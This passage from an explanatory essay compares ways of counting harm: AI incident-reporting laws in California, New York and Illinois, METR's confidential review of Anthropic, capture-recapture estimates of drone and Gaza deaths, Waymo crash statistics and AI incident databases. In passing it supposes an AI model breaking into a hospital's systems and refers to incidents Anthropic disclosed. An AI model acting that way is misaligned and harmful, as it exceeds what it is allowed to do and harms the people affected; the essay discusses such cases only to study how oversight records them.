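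Most of what developers report in California will also stay confidential, because the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. The summary could end up resembling the single official total published for drone strikes in 2016.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. Its definition of an incident closely follows California's. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both states also require large developers to publish safety frameworks that explain how they manage severe risks, but allow them to redact trade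 secrets and security details.

With a shorter deadline, officials get a warning sooner, but the first report may be less accurate. Anthropic took more than a month after its first disclosure to find and publish the fourth incident. Like the people who compiled the drone tallies, New York's officials will need to collect corrections as well as first reports.

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The audits' usefulness will depend on what the auditors can see. An auditor who reads only a company's finished reports could confirm that the company had followed its procedures and still miss a set of transcripts that nobody had searched.

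### Which mistakes each form of disclosure reveals

A developer can publish a single total, publish a record of each case, or give a reviewer confidential access. Each makes different mistakes visible.

| Mistake | Single total | Published case records | Confidential reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figures don't add up | No | Yes | Yes |
| The developer misclassified a case | No | Yes, if the record is detailed enough | Yes, if the reviewer sees the original record |
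| The developer missed a case | Rarely | Yes, if someone outside knows of it | Yes, if the reviewer can search the records |
| The public summary is kinder than the evidence | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| The reviewer misjudged the evidence | – | – | Only if the reviewer publishes enough of it |

Case records are especially useful for finding omissions, because outsiders can compare them with what they know. A hospital that an AI model had broken into could check a developer's list for the incident and complain if it was missing. Outside information of this kind led the Pentagon to count the teenage boy killed near El Burr. A METR reviewer with access to every transcript at Anthropic would lack this kind of information about what happened outside the company.

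There are good reasons not to publish every record. Conversations about suicide contain some of the most private things people write, and a relative or employer might still recognise someone after the names are removed. Other people could use a transcript of a successful break-in to repeat it. In its October announcement, Anthropic gave two reasons for withholding information: some could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

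Commercial secrecy is the reason for redaction that needs the most scrutiny, because a company can cite it to withhold almost anything. Anthropic said it had redacted METR's November assessment to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, if faster progress elsewhere is dangerous. But the redacted information was also the evidence readers most needed to judge how fast Anthropic itself was moving.

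Confidential review avoids many of these problems, but it requires the public to trust the reviewer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra works with METR, so her argument applies partly to her own colleagues. She accepts that readers will have to trust reviewers not to lie, but thinks they should not also have to trust the reviewers' scientific judgement. If a reviewer publishes only a verdict, readers cannot tell a careful investigation from a lenient one. She also thinks that developers' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to "verify", and that producing new evidence is more urgent than auditing existing evidence.

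Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no powers that Anthropic can't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

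METR's published work suggests that it does not simply approve what Anthropic sends it. It has called the company's evidence inadequate more than once, and it said publicly that withheld examples had lowered its opinion of the monitoring. But Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's powers. Anthropic could end METR's access after a review it disliked, which a bank cannot do to its regulator, and this gives METR a reason to be careful about how it words the next review. Illinois will remove part of that problem in 2028 by making an audit compulsory, though a company that can choose its auditor could still look for a lenient one.

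## Estimating harm that no list records

An auditor who can read every file at a company still finds only what someone wrote down. All four counts of drone deaths had the same limit, because they included only deaths that their compilers had recorded. Statisticians who study wars often also estimate how many deaths nobody recorded. Critics can check a recorded count case by case, but it is usually too low, and readers can't tell by how much. An estimate may be closer to the truth, but nobody can name the people it adds, and it can be far off if its assumptions are false.

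### How overlapping lists show what both missed

The best-known method is capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many cases are on none of them. Biologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking the fish in one catch, putting them back, and checking what share of a second catch is marked. For deaths, two lists of names replace the two catches.

Suppose a hospital's list holds 60 names, a human rights group's list holds 50, and 30 names are on both. Together the lists name 80 people. The rights group found 30 of the hospital's 60 dead, which is half. If it also found half of everyone who died, then its 50 names are half of the total, so 100 people died and 20 are on neither list. The general formula is:

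estimated total = names on list A × names on list B / names on both

The estimate here is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. It assumes that being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other.

If the rights group copied many of its names from the hospital, so that 45 match, the estimate falls to about 67. The two lists together name 65 people, so fewer than two seem to be missing. If 100 people died, 35 are actually missing. Copying is particularly dangerous because it makes the combined list look almost complete.

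| Names on both lists | People named | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| 25 | 85 | 120 | 35 |
| 30 | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| 45 | 65 | 67 | 2 |

The other rows show different mistakes. If the hospital mostly serves a city and the rights group mostly works in the villages, only ten names may match, making the estimate far too high. If clerks spell five of the 30 shared names differently and the researcher misses those matches, the estimate rises from 100 to 120.

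Two lists can overlap too much even if their compilers never speak to each other. Suppose 50 of the dead were well known and each list includes 80 per cent of them, while the other 50 were labourers and each list includes 20 per cent of them. Each list then holds 50 names, and about 34 names appear on both. The estimate is about 74 deaths, although 100 people died. The estimate also leaves out anyone whom neither list could have included. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan*, which applied the method to protest deaths, acknowledges that its lists may not have reached smaller towns and outlying regions.

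A third list can help. Suppose the rights group copied from the hospital, and a third organisation independently finds 40 of the 100 dead. If 26 of those 40 are among the 65 names on the first two lists, a researcher can treat those two as a single list and estimate the total as 65 × 40 / 26 = 100, despite the copying. In practice, researchers seldom know which list is independent, so they try several statistical models that allow for links between different pairs of lists. The Sudan researchers did this because two of their lists drew on social media, but they had three lists for only part of the period.

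### Why the method fails on the drone tallies

The Pakistan tallies used many of the same newspapers, which relied on the same unnamed officials, so they resemble the example in which one list copies from the other. If all 414 of New America's strikes were among the Bureau's 430, the formula would give a total of 430, implying that no strike was missing from both lists. Yet leaked American files revealed a strike in May 2007 that no tally had recorded.

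Estimating deaths would be harder still, because it requires matching people across tallies, and the Bureau had names for fewer than a third of the dead. Without names, a researcher can't tell whether four "tribesmen" in one tally are among six "militants" in another. Those it named were also not typical of the dead as a whole.

The Bureau's records and the leaked Pakistani list would make a better pair, because local officials had their own informants. The leaked list also gives times and villages, so a researcher could match the strikes and estimate how many were missing from both. The number of dead would still be unknown, and the two sources would not be fully independent if the officials had also used news reports.

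### Two estimates of deaths in Gaza

In January 2025 The Lancet published a capture-recapture study of the war in Gaza by Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues. They compared hospital lists from Gaza's Ministry of Health, the ministry's online survey in which people reported deaths, and obituaries on social media. The study estimated that 64,260 people had died of traumatic injuries between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry's count for the same period was about 40 per cent lower.

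The economist Michael Spagat and his co-authors criticised the study for relying on the ministry for two of its three lists. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the intervals from the study's plausible models ran from 47,457 to 88,332 deaths. Links between the lists could have pushed the estimate either way. A family that knew a hospital had recorded a death had less reason to report it online, which would reduce the overlap and raise the estimate. Families who reported deaths online may also have been more likely to post obituaries, which would increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

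The method also assumes that the listed names are genuine. In the earlier example, ten invented names on the hospital's list would raise the estimate from 100 to about 117, because they lengthen the list without adding matches. Some have accused the ministry of inflating its figures for political reasons, while others think it left out many people buried under rubble. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* reports that recent studies found no evidence of systematic over-reporting.

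Spagat and colleagues used a household survey instead. Between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025, interviewers visited 2,000 households across 200 sites. They asked one person in each to list everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023 before asking what had happened to each of them. This order made it harder for a family to add a dead cousin from another household, which might also have reported the death. The lists covered 9,729 people, of whom 393 had died violently. The researchers weighted the answers to match Gaza's population before the war.

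| | Capture-recapture study | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths until | 30 June 2024 | 5 January 2025 |
| Evidence | Three overlapping lists | Interviews with 2,000 households |
| Estimated violent deaths | 64,260 | 75,200 |
| 95% confidence interval | 55,298–78,525 | 63,600–86,800 |
| Ministry's count compared with the estimate | 39% lower | 35% lower |

The two totals cover different periods, so the last row is the better comparison. It uses Spagat and colleagues' calculation for both studies, though Common Dreams gives 41 per cent for the first. If the ministry had kept missing 39 per cent of deaths until January, the total would have been about 80,600, which is inside the survey's interval. This agreement is much better evidence than agreement between the drone tallies, because the interviewers collected their own information and did not use the ministry's lists. But the agreement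 is loose, because on the survey's interval alone, the ministry could have missed anything from 23 to 43 per cent of violent deaths.

The survey also had weaknesses. One team recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths, and leaving out its interviews lowers the estimate to 64,100. Spagat and colleagues think this team worked in harder-hit places, and they found no difference between its supervised and unsupervised interviews. Fighting kept interviewers out of Rafah, Gaza City and the north, so they questioned people displaced from those areas. If the people who stayed behind died at higher rates, the estimate could rise by 7 to 27 per cent. The researchers could not interview households with no survivors, and they counted all of the estimated 12,200 missing people as alive.

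An estimate can also show that other figures are too high. One projection put indirect deaths, such as those from disease, at at least four times the number of violent deaths. The survey found about 8,540 more non-violent deaths than normal, or roughly one for every nine violent deaths. That ratio may have risen since, because conditions in Gaza became much worse after January 2025.

Neither study establishes how many of the dead were civilians. Women, children and people over 64 made up 56 per cent of the violent deaths in the survey. The other 32,900 were men aged 18 to 64, and the survey did not determine how many of them were fighters.

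A survey of this size would have estimated drone deaths in Waziristan poorly, even if the army had allowed it. About 1.2 million people lived in North and South Waziristan at the 2017 census. If drones had killed 3,000 of them, a sample of 9,729 people would include about 24 of those deaths. By New America's and the Bureau's figures, two to eight of the 24 would be civilians. Each death in the sample would represent more than 120 in the population, so two extra deaths would add about 250 to the estimate. Surveys suit harms that affect a large share of the population, as in Gaza, where the war had killed more than 3 per cent of people.

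### Driverless cars and the crashes that police never hear about

In comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers, the missing crashes are mostly those of human drivers. US companies have to report crashes involving their automated vehicles, and the cars' sensors record even small bumps, but human drivers often don't report their crashes to the police. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that about 32 per cent of crashes with injuries and at least 60 per cent of those with only property damage go unreported to police.

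Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes a running comparison with human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo takes the human rate from police records and raises it to allow for unreported crashes. If police hear of only 68 per cent of injury crashes, dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 gives the corrected rate.

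The following table shows how much the correction matters. The first and last rows recalculate Waymo's result with other assumptions.

| Share of human injury crashes that police miss | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 74% |
| 32% (Waymo's assumption) | 3.77 | 82% |
| 50% | 5.13 | 87% |

So the correction makes Waymo look better, but the difference exists without it. Waymo's comparison of crashes in which an airbag inflated uses no correction and also shows an 82 per cent reduction. That is probably the stronger evidence, because it is clear whether an airbag inflated and the damage is hard to hide. Waymo also reports an uncorrected 95 per cent reduction in crashes with serious injuries, but this depends on only about three Waymo crashes.

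The correction would matter far more for minor crashes. Waymo's page gives the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported as 60 per cent in one place and 69.7 per cent in another. Correcting for the first figure would multiply the human crash rate by 2.5, and correcting for the second would multiply it by 3.3. Waymo sensibly gives most weight to injuries.

### An independent comparison

The newest outside study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. The researchers removed company-reported crashes that were too minor for most people to report, instead of adjusting the human figures.

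The researchers started with 1,692 company reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Many described the same crash, so the reports covered 977 incidents. The researchers then removed cases that weren't really crashes (in one, a parking gate's arm had come down on a car), those on private property, and those in which the automation was off. They read the company's description of each of the remaining 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 per cent.

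Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. The choice of which crashes to include has an enormous effect on this result:

| Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 driverless crashes in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
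| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Dividing Waymo's reports by its mileage and comparing the result with police records would make its cars look much more dangerous than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues counted "maybe" as "yes", which was the more cautious of the two sensible options because it makes Waymo look worse.

In a sceptical article for the car news site Jalopnik, *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, Hughes (2026) complained that crash data for automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. That is a fair description of the work. The result depends on how three people read descriptions that companies wrote and partly redacted, and Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements were subjective.

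They also suggest that their count of reportable crashes may be too high, because the federal data record police involvement in only 68 per cent of the crashes they marked "yes". But the data also record it in 16 per cent of the 577 crashes they marked "no". Over the whole sample, the police were involved in about 180 crashes, slightly more than the 159 the researchers counted. The difference doesn't threaten the main finding, but it gives little reason to think the count was too high.

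A more serious difficulty is that the comparison depends on where the human drivers were driving. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the injury rates Waymo uses for human drivers, before correction for unreported crashes, are close to those in the IIHS study. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate is about 4.6 per million miles and the IIHS rate is 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's choice is probably fairer to its cars, because busy streets have more crashes. But with the IIHS rate, the company's 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco would be about 64 per cent, even after correcting that rate for unreported crashes.

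Empty cars also lower the injury figures. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. By a rough calculation, if those cars had carried people and led to injuries as often as the occupied ones did, the reduction in injury crashes in the IIHS study would be about 74 per cent instead of 81.

Both comparisons also use the average for all human drivers, including those who were drunk or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for judging how road safety changes when Waymo replaces ordinary driving, but it doesn't show whether the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or future cities.

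### The federal reporting rule

Companies report these crashes under a 2021 NHTSA order. According to the Department of Transportation, the third amended version took effect on 16 June 2025. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* explains that a company must report a crash on a public road if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash was serious enough, for example if someone died or went to hospital, or if an airbag inflated. For driverless cars, the order also covers crashes that cause only property damage, but the 2025 version added a minimum damage amount similar to those in police reporting rules.

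That minimum makes comparisons with human drivers easier, but it makes crash totals from before and after the change hard to compare. Teoh and colleagues judged 78 per cent of the crashes in their sample too minor to report to the police. If the new rule excludes most crashes of that kind, a company's total could fall sharply after June 2025 without any improvement in its cars.

The order also covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. Consumer Reports, in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, criticised the new version for no longer requiring a report when towing is the only trigger, and said the department had missed a chance to deal with under-reporting. An ordinary car with driver assistance usually has fewer sensors than a Waymo, and its maker may never learn of a crash, so the records are probably less complete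 to begin with.

### Why a count needs a measure of use

The federal order also does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors publish little or none. The IIHS team counted 64 reportable driverless crashes for Waymo and 41 for Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in 2023. Those counts alone don't show which company's cars were safer. Cruise's crash rate would have been more than three times Waymo's if its cars had driven 10 million miles, but lower than Waymo's if they had driven 50 million.

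Crash counts can show what kinds of crashes happen even without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across every company that files reports, and makes no claim about rates. In such a comparison, a type of crash can make up a larger share of the total just because other types have become rarer.

Even with mileage, researchers have to decide which miles to count. Waymo's cars drive many miles empty, on the way to a passenger or waiting for one. If half of the miles in the IIHS study were empty, Waymo's 1.28 crashes per million miles would become 2.56 per million miles with a passenger, only 37 per cent below the human rate. Nobody outside Waymo can calculate the actual rate, because the company doesn't publish separate mileage with and without passengers.

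Most other uses of AI have no agreed unit of use like the mile. A chatbot's harms could be divided by users, conversations or messages, and the choice changes the rate. In OpenAI's estimates, the share of weekly users who showed signs of suicidal planning was three times the share of messages that did. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more recorded incidents than any company in its sample except Alphabet. Both companies have a great many users and get heavy press coverage, so they would probably rank near the top even if their products were safer than average.

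*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) tries to track incidents relative to use over time, and finds a decline. But it also suggests that newspapers are probably ignoring more AI incidents as the technology becomes routine, and that this outweighs the extra attention AI now gets. If so, the records are becoming less complete, and the news-based data could show a decline even if AI were becoming no safer.

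### Could incident databases support an estimate?

Driverless cars allow a rare test of how well news-based databases track real events. California requires companies testing these cars to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The database recorded at most four incidents a month, and none in more than half of the months.

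The monthly numbers barely moved together. Their correlation was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rose and fell in step. Allowing for delays of up to six months produced no statistically significant link. The comparison puts the database at some disadvantage, because the database also included incidents outside California and crashes involving Teslas under human supervision. Still, it suggests that a rise in the database's monthly count is very weak evidence that cars are crashing more.

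Abraham and colleagues also divided the database's incidents by the miles driven in California. The count stayed flat, while the rate per million miles seemed to fall. They take this as a sign that the incidents are explained by more driving rather than worse driving. That may be right, but a trend that strong would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time. For deepfakes (fake images, video or audio made with AI), they had no measure of use, so they counted the "stars" people had given to deepfake software on GitHub, a code-sharing site. But a star only bookmarks the software, and one person who never stars anything could make thousands of fakes.

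Capture-recapture would not solve these problems, because the main databases depend on the same press. The MIT tracker is the clearest case, since it takes all its records from the AI Incident Database. If the formula were applied to those two, it would give a total equal to the AI Incident Database's own size, as if no incidents were missing. The OECD monitor collects its own articles, but a story in a major newspaper that reaches either the monitor or the AI Incident Database is likely to reach both.

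News coverage can also start with a database. Abraham and colleagues describe an AI Incident Database blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline reported fraud "on an industrial scale" and attributed the finding to a "study". If another database then recorded that article, the new entry would look like separate confirmation.

Matching records would also be difficult because the databases don't always count the same unit. The AI Incident Database sometimes puts several related events in one record, while the OECD monitor had at least four entries that covered the Minab school strike. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives 1,460 incidents for the AI Incident Database and 9,218 for the OECD monitor, not counting hazards. If a researcher matched 1,000 of them, the formula would give a total of about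 13,500. If a stricter definition of a match reduced the matches to 500, the estimate would double to about 27,000.

Newer collections have similar limits. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which records failures of AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes. One research site supplied its largest block of records, and companies that disclose more problems look worse. Each attack also gets a single record, however many victims it had.

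A workable estimate would need lists from people who learn of harm in different ways. For suicides after long conversations with a chatbot, a researcher might compare coroners' files with cases the company found in its own logs. Coroners would have to start asking about chatbots routinely, and the company would have to learn which of its users had died. Lawsuits would make a poor third list, because they generate much of the press coverage and may prompt both the coroner and the company to look.

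Surveys could measure more common harms, such as losing money after following a chatbot's advice. They would work badly for deaths, for the same reason that a survey of Waziristan would have found few civilian deaths. They would also miss people who don't know that AI affected them. If a screening program wrongly rejects a woman's job application, she may think the employer preferred someone else, and then she won't appear in a newspaper, a court file or a survey of people harmed by AI.
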